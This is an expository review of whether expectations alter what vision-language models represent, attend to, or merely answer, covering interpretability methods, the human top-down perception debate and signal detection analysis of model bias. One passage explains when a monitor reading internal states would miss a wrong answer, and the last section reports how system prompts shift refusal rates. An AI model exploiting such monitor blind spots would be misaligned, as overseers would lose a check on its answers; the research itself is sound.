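# Do a model's expectations change what it represents, what it attends to, or only what it answers?

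## The question, and how a model's internal states are read and altered

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. When a user asks what is in a picture, the model's answer depends partly on the picture and partly on expectation, meaning information about how probable an input or an answer is before the input itself is considered. The two usually agree, but when they conflict, the answer sometimes follows the expectation. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder. When asked what is on the pirate's shoulder, a model may answer "parrot".

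We can tell little from the wrong word about what caused it. The expectation may have changed the representation, so that the model's internal description of the bird was more parrot-like than it would have been had the same bird been on a falconer's arm. Every later step would then have worked correctly, but on a faulty description. This would be a top-down effect, in which beliefs, goals or expectations influence how an input is represented, as opposed to how it is reported.

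The model may instead have represented the eagle well enough but made little use of that part of the picture, so that its answer depended on whatever marks the man as a pirate. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, give some reason to think this happens. They found that in the open model LLaVA-1.5, the words of the question drew on many irrelevant background regions. When they blocked the connections from the text to selected regions, accuracy on a set of questions about real-world scenes rose from 55.6% to 61.6%. The higher figure is an upper bound, because they tried many ways of blocking for each image and counted a success if any of them gave the right answer, including some that did so by luck.

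The remaining explanation is that the model represented the eagle and could use that information to answer, but was still biased towards answering "parrot". A tendency to favour one answer whatever the picture shows is called a response bias. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied a similar error, in which a model calls a blue banana yellow. They could recover the true colour from the models' early layers about as well when the answer was wrong as when it was right. This is evidence against a damaged representation, but it does not alone show whether the models failed to use the colour or used it but were more strongly biased towards "yellow".

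The difference affects how the error can be fixed. If the representation was damaged, the parts of the model that process the picture need retraining. If the region was little used, it may be enough to redirect the flow of information, for example by masking the background. If the answer was merely tilted, a correction at the last step may be enough. The difference also matters for monitoring, in which software reads a model's internal states to check its answers. Suppose the picture shows an eagle and the model answers "parrot". If the answer was merely tilted, a monitor trained to recognise birds would detect an eagle and could flag the mismatch. If the region was little used, the monitor would still detect the eagle, provided it read the part of the model that holds the picture and not the part that produces the answer. But if the representation itself had changed, the monitor would detect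 a parrot too and would raise no alarm. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) treats gaps between what a model represents and what it answers as a central concern for assessing the honesty of language models.

### Positions, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "Colosseum" is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token occupies one position in the prompt. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B), and passes it through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at one position after one layer. The residual stream is the running vector that the model keeps for a position and updates at every layer.

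Each layer updates a token's vector by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have written. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. Different directions within the same vector can therefore hold different information. An expectation could add parrot-related information at the bird's position and leave the eagle information intact. Calling the vector "more parrot-like" obscures this possibility.

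Each layer has a component that works on every position separately and another, called attention, that moves information between positions. For position i, an attention head computes a weight A(i, j) for every position j that it may read from, with the weights summing to 1. It also computes a value vector v(j) from the residual stream at each of those positions. It then forms the weighted sum

r(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · v(j)

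and adds a linear transformation of r(i) to the residual stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two ingredients are separable. The attention weights fix where information comes from, and the values fix what is carried. Two pictures could draw exactly the same weight to the bird and pass on different birds. For the same reason attention weights are not a measure of selective attention in the psychologist's sense, the priority given to whatever matters for the task: a large weight may carry a value with nothing relevant in it.

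Most language models also apply a causal mask. Before turning the scores for each pair of positions into weights, the model adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, which makes its weight zero. Each position therefore receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so a question that follows a picture cannot alter the activations at the picture's positions. Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, point out that Gemma 3 relaxes this mask so that the tokens of one image can attend to each other in both directions, but they still cannot attend to the text that follows. The related model T5Gemma 2 has an encoder without a causal mask, so its image tokens can attend to the question.

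The input positions hold the text or image that the model has to judge. The answer position is the last position of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. Whatever the model reports about the bird has to travel from the input positions to the answer position, either directly or through the words in between.

### How a picture enters a language model

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A separate network called a vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. A small connector network then maps each vector into the space that the language model uses for its own tokens. The resulting image tokens go into the prompt alongside the text, and the language model processes them as it does words. Gemma 3 uses 256 image tokens for every picture.

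The phrase "the activations at the image positions" is harder to apply to other designs. Qwen3-VL feeds features from several layers of its vision encoder into several layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), so the vectors at the first layer do not contain everything the language model receives from the picture. Among the eleven open models that Vankadaru and DuTell compared, Fuyu has no vision encoder, and Emu3 turns the picture into discrete symbols from the same vocabulary as its text. Llama 3.2 Vision has no image positions in its sequence because it receives image information through a separate attention step.

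### Probabilities and log-odds

After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the answer position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, and obtains one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token is proportional to the exponential of its logit. For two candidate answers the shared normalising factor cancels, which leaves

log [p(eagle) / p(parrot)] = logit(eagle) − logit(parrot)

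This quantity is the log-odds of "eagle" against "parrot". At zero the two are equally probable, at +2 "eagle" is about seven times as probable as "parrot", and at −2 "parrot" is about seven times as probable as "eagle". Vankadaru and DuTell use the same difference, which they call the margin, to track a model's preference between the answer the picture supports and the one the expectation supports.

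Log-odds are convenient because they let us combine evidence and expectation by adding them. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* (Seriès and Seitz, 2013) presents Bayes' rule as the standard framework for expectations in human vision. The rule multiplies the probability of a hypothesis before the data by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. With two hypotheses, the log-odds after seeing the picture therefore equal the prior log-odds plus the logarithm of the ratio of the picture's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other.

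Suppose a blurred picture is five times as probable if the bird is an eagle as if it is a parrot, but parrots are twenty times as common as eagles on the shoulders of pirates. The sum of the evidence and prior terms is log 5 − log 20, or about −1.4, so "parrot" is four times as probable as "eagle". If the bird is an eagle, even an ideal observer would give the wrong answer. An error in the direction of the expectation therefore does not prove a defect, though it becomes suspicious when the picture is clear enough to outweigh odds of twenty to one. The prior term is also the same whichever bird the picture shows, so psychologists can separate sensitivity (how well answers distinguish eagles from parrots) from the criterion (how much evidence it takes to answer "eagle"). We cannot tell from the sum where in the network the expectation entered, or whether it altered the evidence term.

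### Reading and altering activations

Lincroft and colleagues divide the methods for looking inside a model into those that only read internal states, such as probes and the logit lens, and those that change a state and record the effect on the output, such as steering and activation patching.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version to study what individual layers contribute. If a probe can tell eagles from parrots using the activations at the input positions, the information is present there in an accessible form. However, the model may not be using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a limit of probing in general.

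The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate activation to show which answer that activation favours so far. It can miss a lot, particularly in images. Across 15 vision-language models, Krojer and colleagues could interpret 24% of image tokens with the logit lens and 68% with a method that compares each image token with words in the context of whole sentences. A model may therefore represent an object that the logit lens doesn't show.

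Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken a concept. The vector is often the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input, here eagles and parrots. If the answer changes, the vector's direction can influence it. The direction a probe finds is not necessarily the right one to add. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical question answering, found that probe directions and average-difference directions classified a model's failures about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%, where chance is about a third) but pointed different ways, with cosines between 0.23 and 0.54, where 1 means identical directions.

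Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure with sentences such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", but it can also be applied to pictures. Suppose a model correctly identifies an eagle in one picture, and a second picture is identical except that it shows a parrot. Copying activations from the eagle run into the parrot run tests whether they are sufficient to produce "eagle". Copying activations from the parrot run into the eagle run tests whether the ones they replace were necessary. The two tests can disagree. If either of two components is enough to produce "eagle", replacing one in the eagle run won't change the answer, even though that component is sufficient. If both are needed, copying only one into the parrot run won't produce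 "eagle", even though that component is necessary. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring the effect as the change in the logit difference between the two answers, which is the same log-odds as above.

### Learned and prompted expectations

In the pirate example, nobody mentioned parrots to the model, so the expectation came from training and is stored in the model's weights. Such an expectation can affect any stage of processing, including the vision encoder, which in the usual design receives only the picture. An expectation can also come from the prompt, for instance from a statement that a parrot will appear or that nine out of ten birds in a collection are parrots. The cue is the part of a prompt or experiment that sets up an expectation.

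Seriès and Seitz make a similar distinction for human vision, between structural and contextual expectations. Structural expectations are defaults, mostly built up over a lifetime, that apply to nearly everything a person sees. For example, people assume that light comes from above, so a shaded disc looks like a bump or a dent depending on which way up it is. Contextual expectations come from instructions, cues or surroundings. They form quickly, mostly apply only in the situation that produced them, and can temporarily override a structural expectation. Seriès and Seitz add that thousands of trials in one setting may turn a contextual expectation into a structural one. The distinction is sharper in a language model, because a prompt doesn't change the weights.

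Prompted and learned expectations require different experimental designs. Researchers can add or remove a prompted expectation while keeping the picture the same. A learned expectation is present in every run, so researchers either estimate its strength by asking the model the question without the picture, as Vankadaru and DuTell do, or alter the picture to contradict what the model has learned.

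Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, combined the two kinds. They showed models altered pictures, such as a three-legged peacock that a model says has two legs, and asked whether the models couldn't count the legs or a learned expectation overrode the count. They then added up to 32 solved examples with other pictures to the prompt, balancing the answers as far as possible so that none was favored for being frequent. With 16 examples, the largest model they tested, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, gained 27.2 percentage points on the altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones, so in many cases the ability to count correctly was already there.

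It is harder to say how the examples helped. Wang and colleagues report that attention moved from the cue for the expectation ("peacock") to the cue for the evidence ("leg"), which fits the idea that the models had made little use of the relevant region. But the examples mixed ordinary and altered pictures, and a prompt in which odd animals are common also creates an expectation. On leg counting, the 32-billion-parameter version gained 32.6 points on altered animals and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the models' unreliable counting. A weaker bias towards the usual number of legs would also produce a gain and a loss like these, even if the model represented and used the pictures exactly as before.

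## Rival explanations of top-down effects in human perception

Psychologists have long had to separate the same explanations in people. Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, trace the dispute to 1947, when Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children judged coins to be larger than cardboard discs of the same size. Children from poor families gave larger estimates than children from wealthy ones. The children may have seen the coins as larger or only reported them as larger. Later experimenters could reproduce the effect only when people judged the coins from memory. The New Look, the movement that the study had started, lost momentum.

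The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of the opposing view in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that perception is encapsulated, meaning that the systems that turn light into a visible scene use only their own input and built-in rules, not everything else the person believes or wants. Visual illusions are the standard evidence. Two grey rectangles that send equal amounts of light to the eye can look like different shades because of their surroundings, even to someone who has measured them. As de Haas, Schwarzkopf and Rees (2016) point out, Fodor claimed only that some of a person's background information is unavailable to some perceptual mechanisms. Zenon Pylyshyn (1999) likewise defended the encapsulation of "early vision" rather than of everything a person sees. He also emphasised that when a belief does penetrate perception, what the person sees should be rationally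 connected to what the person believes.

By then a second wave of studies had begun. Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported effects of beliefs, desires, emotions or language on what people see. According to these papers, desirable objects look closer, hills look steeper to people with heavy backpacks, and the world looks darker to people who have been thinking about their own misdeeds. They concluded that none of the papers gave compelling evidence of a top-down effect. They deny that a belief, desire or emotion directly changes what a person sees. This claim is broader than Fodor's or Pylyshyn's because it covers conscious visual experience as well as the processing behind it. It is still narrower than their paper's title suggests, because it leaves out trivial cases, such as closing one's eyes, and effects that they regard as internal to perception, such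 as the influence of surrounding objects or of sounds. They attribute the apparent evidence to six pitfalls, all of which have counterparts in experiments on models.

### The El Greco fallacy

Stretched vision cannot explain the oddly long bodies in El Greco's paintings, although some art historians once supposed that a severe astigmatism had stretched everything the painter saw. The astigmatism would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so he would have had to paint a figure in its true proportions to make it look like the sitter.

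Firestone and Scholl turned this into a test. In the original study of guilt and darkness, people recalled an ethical or an unethical act and then rated the brightness of the room by choosing a number. Suppose that guilt makes a room of brightness B look darker by an amount d(room). A guilty person would then choose a lower number, as the original study found. Now replace the numbers with real grey patches. If guilt darkens everything in view, it also darkens a patch of brightness P, by an amount d(patch). The person picks the patch that looks as bright as the room, so

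P − d(patch) = B − d(room), and therefore P = B − [d(room) − d(patch)]

When the two distortions are equal, they cancel whatever their size, and P = B. If guilt darkened vision in this way, guilty people would therefore choose the same patch as everyone else. When Firestone and Scholl ran the experiment, people who had recalled an unethical act still chose a darker patch. Something other than darkened vision must have produced the difference, but the test cannot show what.

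The formula measures only the difference between two distortions, which leaves the argument open to an objection. Firestone and Scholl ran a similar test on a report that gaps look narrower to people holding a wide rod, supposedly because the gaps are harder to get through. They had people match the gap to a second gap between two poles, and the effect remained. Hackel, Larson and colleagues (2016) object that people expected to pass through only the first gap, so the rod might have narrowed only that one. This is a reasonable objection to the rod experiment, though the second gap was also wide enough to pass through in principle. It has less force for guilt, which was supposed to darken the world in general. The rod effect also has a simpler explanation, which is that participants guessed what the rod was for and answered accordingly. Firestone reports in *Précis of "Cognition does not affect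 perception"* that the effect disappeared when participants were told the rod was there to help them balance, like a tightrope walker's pole.

Firestone and Scholl present the El Greco fallacy as one case of a more general error, testing for an effect where a theory predicts one without checking that it disappears where the theory predicts no effect. A model experiment can include this check by adding a comparison item that the model processes under the same cue. For example, a prompt might describe a photograph as gloomy, then ask the model to match its brightness to one of several grey patches that appear later in the prompt. If the cue darkened the model's representation of every image, it would darken the patches too and leave the match unchanged.

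### Judgment and demand

A person can see that a shoe is red but can only infer that it is expensive. Distance and size are harder cases because people can both see and infer them. After throwing a heavy ball at a target, people estimate that the target is farther away than they do after throwing a light one. It may look farther away, or they may conclude from the effort that it must be farther than it looks. Firestone and Scholl describe an experiment in which Woods and colleagues (2009) varied the question. They found the effect when they asked how far away people felt the target to be, taking nonvisual factors into account, but not when they asked how far away it visually appeared.

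The wording of a prompt can lead a model to draw conclusions in the same way. If a caption mentions that a dog has bitten someone, a model may reasonably use the caption when asked whether the dog looks dangerous. It has less reason to do so when asked whether the dog's teeth are showing.

People also try to work out what an experimenter wants. In the backpack study, participants put on a heavy backpack for no stated reason and then estimated the slope of a hill, so the hypothesis was fairly easy to guess. When Durgin and colleagues (2009) told some participants that the backpack contained monitoring equipment, it no longer affected their slope estimates. Many participants stated the hypothesis when questioned afterwards, and the backpack had affected only those participants' estimates.

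Clore and Proffitt (2016) dispute this evidence. They argue that Durgin's two-metre ramp was too short for a load to make much difference to anyone climbing it, and that the cover story and a noisy fan on the backpack encouraged people to discount its weight. They also cite a study without a backpack, in which Taylor-Covill and Eves found that people with more body fat judged stairs to be steeper, and that the estimates changed as body fat changed. Participants are unlikely to have guessed that hypothesis from the experiment, so demand is a poor explanation of the result. The result could still reflect judgment rather than perception, since people who find stairs tiring may conclude that the stairs are steep.

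A prompt can make the wanted answer just as obvious, for instance if the user says the bird is surely a parrot and then asks whether it is. If the model then answers yes more often, this may only be a response bias, which signal detection analysis can separate from a change in sensitivity.

### Stimuli, attention and memory

Most of the effects in this literature are too small for a reader to notice. If you put a $1 bill next to a $100 bill, you can see that the $100 bill does not look closer. One exception is a pair of photographs from Levin and Banaji (2006), a Black face and a White face with the same average luminance, in which the Black face looks visibly darker. But the photographs differ in other ways. The Black face seems to have a light shining on it, and the White face has darker eyes. The visual system takes lighting into account when it estimates how dark a surface is. Firestone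 and Scholl blurred the photographs until the vast majority of observers said the two faces were the same race. Those observers still judged the blurred Black face to be darker.

Baker and Levin (2016) replied that about 75% of people could identify the races of the blurred faces when they had to choose. Firestone answers that the argument depends only on the people who did not notice a difference in race, and they also showed the effect. This answer is sound, and the blurred pictures establish that low-level features are enough to make one face look darker than the other. But race might still contribute when the pictures are sharp, as Firestone and Scholl acknowledge.

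Prompts have the same problem. Two cues that set up different expectations also differ in wording and often in length, so a control prompt has to match the cue as closely as possible in both. Otherwise, a change in the model's activations may come from the wording or length rather than the expectation.

Thought can also change experience by directing attention. The Necker cube is a line drawing that people can see in two orientations, and many can switch between them at will. The philosopher Paul Churchland took this as evidence that a viewer's assumptions help determine what the viewer sees. Later experiments showed that the switch depends on which corner of the cube a person attends to, because attended surfaces tend to look closer. Firestone and Scholl compare such shifts of attention to moving one's eyes or turning on a light. Like those actions, a shift of attention changes the input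 to vision, and its effect is the same whatever the person's reason for it.

They suspect that attention explains many other reports, although they admit they have fewer case studies for this pitfall than for the others. For example, golfers who putt well judge the hole to be larger, but Cañal-Bruland and colleagues (2011) found that the effect disappeared if something hid the hole when the player struck the ball.

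The corresponding confound in a model is relevance. The sentence "there is probably a parrot on his shoulder" makes one answer more probable, but it also indicates which part of the picture is relevant. An experimenter must vary probability and relevance separately to find out which had the effect.

The last pitfall is mistaking an effect on memory for an effect on vision. To recognise something, a person has to match what is in view to something stored, and a belief or mood might make the stored item easier to retrieve without improving vision. Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) showed people words and non-words for 40 to 60 milliseconds and found that they identified moral words, such as "illegal", more accurately than others, such as "limited". They suggested that moral matters have privileged access to awareness. However, the moral words were also related to one another ("law", "crime", "guilty"),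 and it has been clear since the 1970s that reading one word makes related words easier to recognise. Firestone reports getting the same advantage with words for clothing, such as "robe" and "slippers", and again with words about transport, which suggests that the advantage comes from the words being related rather than from their moral content.

Language models have usually been trained on text about the best-known test pictures. A model that recognises the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit may mention both animals because its training text did. In that case, its answer is weak evidence of how it represented the lines on the page.

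Cutler and Norris (2016) find the same pitfalls throughout research on speech as in research on vision. Listeners tend to report a sound halfway between "d" and "t" as "d" before "-eep" and as "t" before "-eek", because "deep" and "teak" are words. This effect is stronger when people respond slowly, which suggests that knowledge of words affects the answer they choose more than it affects what they hear.

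### Replies to Firestone and Scholl

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published *Cognition does not affect perception* with 34 commentaries. In one of them, Howe and Carter (2016) argue that in hallucinations and mental imagery, top-down effects drive perception rather than merely influence it, and that both cases avoid all six pitfalls. Someone who pictures an apple is not misjudging a stimulus, and there is no second stimulus that might differ from the first in brightness or shape.

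Firestone and Scholl list imagery, along with recall and reward processing, among the things visual cortex does besides seeing. They treat it as a different activity that shares some machinery with perception. But they define perception to include conscious visual experience, and a vivid hallucination is a visual experience, so the objection from imagery and hallucination has some force against their sweeping claim. It does much less to defend the studies they criticised, which were about how people see a coin or a hill that is actually there. When there is no apple in front of a person, there is no perception of the apple for a belief to distort. An argument from hallucinations would also have to show that what people hallucinate follows from what they believe or want.

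The objection from attention is stronger. In an experiment by de Haas and colleagues, people performed an easy or a hard task at the centre of their vision while patterns moved through the area around it. The patterns were identical in both conditions, but the hard task left less attention for them. During the hard task, the early visual areas V1 to V3 represented the surroundings less sharply, and the parts of space they responded to shifted outwards. In the intraparietal sulcus, which has larger receptive fields, the shift was inwards. If attention only altered the input, as turning one's head does, we would expect a similar shift at every stage.

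People can also attend to a feature instead of a place. When someone attends to one direction of motion, neurons that prefer that direction respond more strongly, those that prefer other directions respond less, and the tuning of neurons shifts towards the attended direction. Ned Block (2016) regards this as a direct effect of cognition on perception that depends on the content of the thought. Vinson, Abney and colleagues, in *Perception, As You Make It*, add that attention improves contrast sensitivity, acuity and d′, a measure of sensitivity that a bias in answering cannot change by itself.

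Firestone and Scholl anticipated part of this reply. They allow that attention can shape perception in richer ways than by changing the input, and they restrict the pitfall to simple changes in what a person focuses on. They also note that vision science already accepts effects of attention, so such effects could hardly be revolutionary. But a finding doesn't have to be revolutionary to be a counterexample. The reply stands because, once they allow the richer effects, they can maintain that cognition has no direct influence on perception only by excluding attention from the claim.

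Block's objection does not vindicate the studies of hills and coins, though. If hungry people judge a muffin to be larger because they pay more attention to it, then hunger has changed their attention, and attention has changed the muffin's apparent size, which is a familiar effect. The objection also does not undermine the distinction between perception and cognition. Block thinks that attention to features works through perceptual mechanisms and does not support the view that there is no such distinction.

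Andy Clark (2016) would go further. He favours predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and passes on the errors. Attention sets how much weight each error signal gets, at every level, so it continually adjusts the balance between expectation and evidence. If the theory is right, there is little point in treating attention as a confound to be ruled out. Clark concedes that deciding between this theory and Firestone and Scholl's view will take new kinds of experiment.

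Several commentators appeal to anatomy. Vinson and colleagues point out that V1, the first visual area of the cortex, receives signals from many other areas, including auditory cortex and the amygdala. Firestone and Scholl accept that these connections exist but argue that most brain areas do several jobs, so a connection into visual cortex does not tell us which mental process it influences. Moshe Gur (2016) agrees, and argues more specifically that V1 is the only area that represents space as finely as people see it, and that the signals it receives from higher areas are too diffuse to alter one small part of a scene without affecting the rest. Those signals could broadly shift attention, but they could not change a single stroke of a Chinese character. The existence of these connections is therefore not evidence that beliefs influence V1.

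The most general complaint is that the line between perception and cognition is ill-defined. Vinson and colleagues observe that even to detect a simple shape, a participant must understand the instructions, remember them and attend to the right thing. They doubt that anyone could isolate the contribution of perception in an experiment with enough cognitive content to test for top-down effects. Firestone and Scholl use illusions to show that there is a line, since people can see one thing while knowing another. They do not say exactly where it falls, and it may not exist at all in a transformer. But a distinction can be useful without being sharp. Woods and colleagues got different results when they asked how far away the target appeared than when they asked how far away it felt, which is hard to explain if seeing and judging are the same.

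Vinson and colleagues also offer two demonstrations. One is the duck-rabbit, which people can switch between seeing as a duck and as a rabbit at will. Attention to different parts of the figure seems adequate to explain this. The other is sine-wave speech, a drastically simplified recording of speech that most people first hear as strange squeaks. Once they learn that it is speech, and in some cases what the words are, they hear someone talking and cannot fully go back to hearing squeaks. This change is obvious to the listener, so it is hard to attribute to demand or to a considered judgment.

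Firestone and Scholl's thesis is about vision, not speech, but they discuss a similar case. Lupyan and Ward (2013) found that hearing the word "kangaroo" helped people detect a picture of a kangaroo that a flickering image in the other eye was keeping out of awareness. Firestone and Scholl propose that the word activates a memory of what kangaroos look like, which makes faint traces of the picture easier to recognise. This explanation is less convincing for sine-wave speech, because the listener heard the squeaks clearly beforehand and what changed was how they sounded. If that counts as an effect on memory, then memory can alter experience, and perception and memory are much less separate than Firestone and Scholl's last pitfall requires.

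## Response bias: separating sensitivity from the criterion

Since the 1950s, sensory researchers have used signal detection theory to separate response bias from changes in sensitivity. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the yes-no experiment, in which a dim pattern or a quiet sound is present on only some trials. The same calculations apply when one of two things is always present and the observer has to say which.

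Suppose a model has to label many pictures of birds "parrot" or "eagle". The hit rate, H, is the share of parrots it calls parrots. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of eagles it calls parrots. Calling the pirate's eagle a parrot is therefore a false alarm.

The theory assumes that each picture yields a certain amount of evidence for "parrot", x, which varies from picture to picture. In the equal-variance version, x follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for both birds, with a mean of +d'/2 for parrots and −d'/2 for eagles. The distance between the means, d', is the sensitivity. The model answers "parrot" whenever x exceeds the criterion, c, which is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two means. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

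H = Φ(d'/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

The inverse of Φ, written z, converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. Applying it to both equations gives z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(FA) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first leaves d', and adding them leaves −2c:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

A negative c means that the model answers "parrot" even when the evidence slightly favours an eagle. Here are three cases, rounded to one decimal place:

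| Case | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | .84 | .16 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Shifted criterion | .93 | .31 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Higher sensitivity | .93 | .07 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.0 | 0 |

Accuracy on parrots rises from 84% to 93% whether the criterion shifted or sensitivity rose, so an experimenter has to test eagles too to tell which happened. If the criterion shifted, the model calls almost a third of the eagles parrots, and its overall accuracy falls from 84% to 81% when the two birds are equally common.

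### Computing d' from log-odds

A language model's log-odds contain more information than its answer, because they show how strongly it favours "parrot" for each picture. We can use them to compute d' without choosing a threshold. An ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen parrot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen eagle. Under the equal-variance model, the difference between two such scores has a mean of d' and a variance of 2, so

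AUC = Φ(d'/√2), and therefore d' = √2 · z(AUC)

For example, suppose the log-odds of "parrot" against "eagle" are −1, 1 and 2 for three parrots and −3, −0.5 and 0.5 for three eagles. The parrot has the higher score in seven of the nine parrot-eagle pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or .78, and d' is about 1.1. If a cue then adds 4 to every score, all six become positive and the model calls every bird a parrot. But adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order, so the parrot still has the higher score in the same seven pairs and d' is unchanged.

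### How far a stated base rate should move the criterion

Bayes' rule adds the prior log-odds to the evidence term, which for the normal distributions above simplifies to d' · x. If p is the share of parrots, then

posterior log-odds = d' · x + ln[p / (1 − p)]

An ideal observer answers "parrot" when the sum is above zero, which means that its criterion is

c = −ln[p / (1 − p)] / d'

When d' is 2 and 80% of trials show parrots, the best criterion is about −0.7. An observer who uses it is right about 89% of the time, compared with 84% for one who keeps the criterion at zero. The criterion should move further when the evidence is weaker. With a d' of 0.5, it should be about −2.8, where the observer calls nearly everything a parrot. Shifting the criterion to match a stated base rate is therefore not in itself a fault, since keeping it fixed wastes information.

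People's criteria shift with their expectations. The review *Modelling decision-making biases* (Cerracchio, Miletić and Forstmann, 2023) describes an experiment in which a coloured cue indicated whether a striped patch had a 67% or 33% chance of moving. The cue shifted participants' criterion, while their previous answers affected their sensitivity. Most of the reviewed studies that manipulated probability found an effect mainly on the criterion, but one also found an effect on sensitivity.

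### What language models do with a base rate

Laubrock ran this kind of experiment on six open base models and their post-trained versions. A base model has learned only to continue text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries were written by a person or by an AI. Laubrock calculated the log-odds of "AI" against "human" from the models' next-word probabilities. In some prompts, an added sentence gave the share of AI texts in the study as 20%, 50% or 80%.

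Raising the prior from 20% to 80% moves the prior log-odds from −1.39 to +1.39. An ideal observer's log-odds should therefore rise by ln 16, or 2.77 nats (natural-log units), for every text, however clear its authorship. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40 nats on average. After post-training, five of the six models' log-odds rose too much, by 3.67 to 10.93 nats. Those of the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, rose by 1.21 nats, about as much as its base model's.

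The post-trained models' overreaction to the base rate is partly general overconfidence and partly sensitivity to phrasing, so we should not conclude that post-training made them trust the base rate four times too much. A model whose log-odds are all twice as large as they should be will shift by 5.5 nats even if it gives the base rate and the text their proper relative weights. Laubrock found that the post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. Relative to the spread among texts of the same class, the shift was 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations in the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 after post-training, a much smaller difference than in the raw log-odds. When the sentence named the human share first, the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61 nats.

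Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24 it could not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. Across all 72, the criterion moved by an average of 1.19, while sensitivity (d') changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction. The change in d' was statistically reliable in 28 comparisons, so sensitivity was not strictly constant. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for both measures to move freely, the criterion shifted reliably every time and d' only three times.

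These small changes in d' indicate how the models used the sentence. If the models had only added a prior, the order of the texts could not have changed. The base models came close to only adding a prior, but in the post-trained models the shift varied considerably from text to text.

A criterion can also move without any statement about probabilities. In Laubrock's experiment, reversing the order of the two options in the question moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and d' by 0.16. The base version of OLMo 2 called 89% of the chat messages AI-written with one order and none of them with the other. A criterion measured with a single wording therefore reflects the wording as well as the model, so experimenters have to average over both orders to measure the effect of an expectation.

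### Sensitivity below chance

Several of Laubrock's models had a negative d'. The post-trained Qwen3-8B, for example, had a d' of −1.01 on the newspaper passages. This corresponds to an AUC of about .24, so the model gives a random human passage a higher AI score than a random AI passage about three times out of four.

Response bias cannot produce this result. A bias towards "human" lowers every text's score, so the model may call everything human, but it cannot push the AI texts' scores below those of the human texts. The models must have taken some properties of the texts as evidence for the wrong answer. Laubrock found that on the chat messages most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and low readability as signs of AI authorship, although the AI messages in that collection relied more on verbs and had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones.

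The d' of a model's answers depends on every step between the input and the answer, so a lower d' may mean that the model represented the input less well or that it made worse use of an equally good representation. Probes of the models' activations separated the human and AI texts well, with a median d' of 1.35 for the chat messages and higher values for the other two collections, even though the models' answers were often near or below chance.

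### Instructions and answer words

Instructions and the consequences of errors can shift a criterion, just as expectations can. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with eight types of system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a user's request. Each type had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with added instructions for doubtful cases. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

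The average criterion was 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering, and the difference was in the same direction in all 13 models. For a model with a d' of 2.4, this means refusing 82% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and 6.7% of safe requests instead of 4.0%. More detailed prompts lowered the criterion from 0.51 to 0.36 but had no reliable effect on d', which stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Developers who looked only at how many unsafe requests the models refused would wrongly conclude that these prompts had made the models better at recognising danger.

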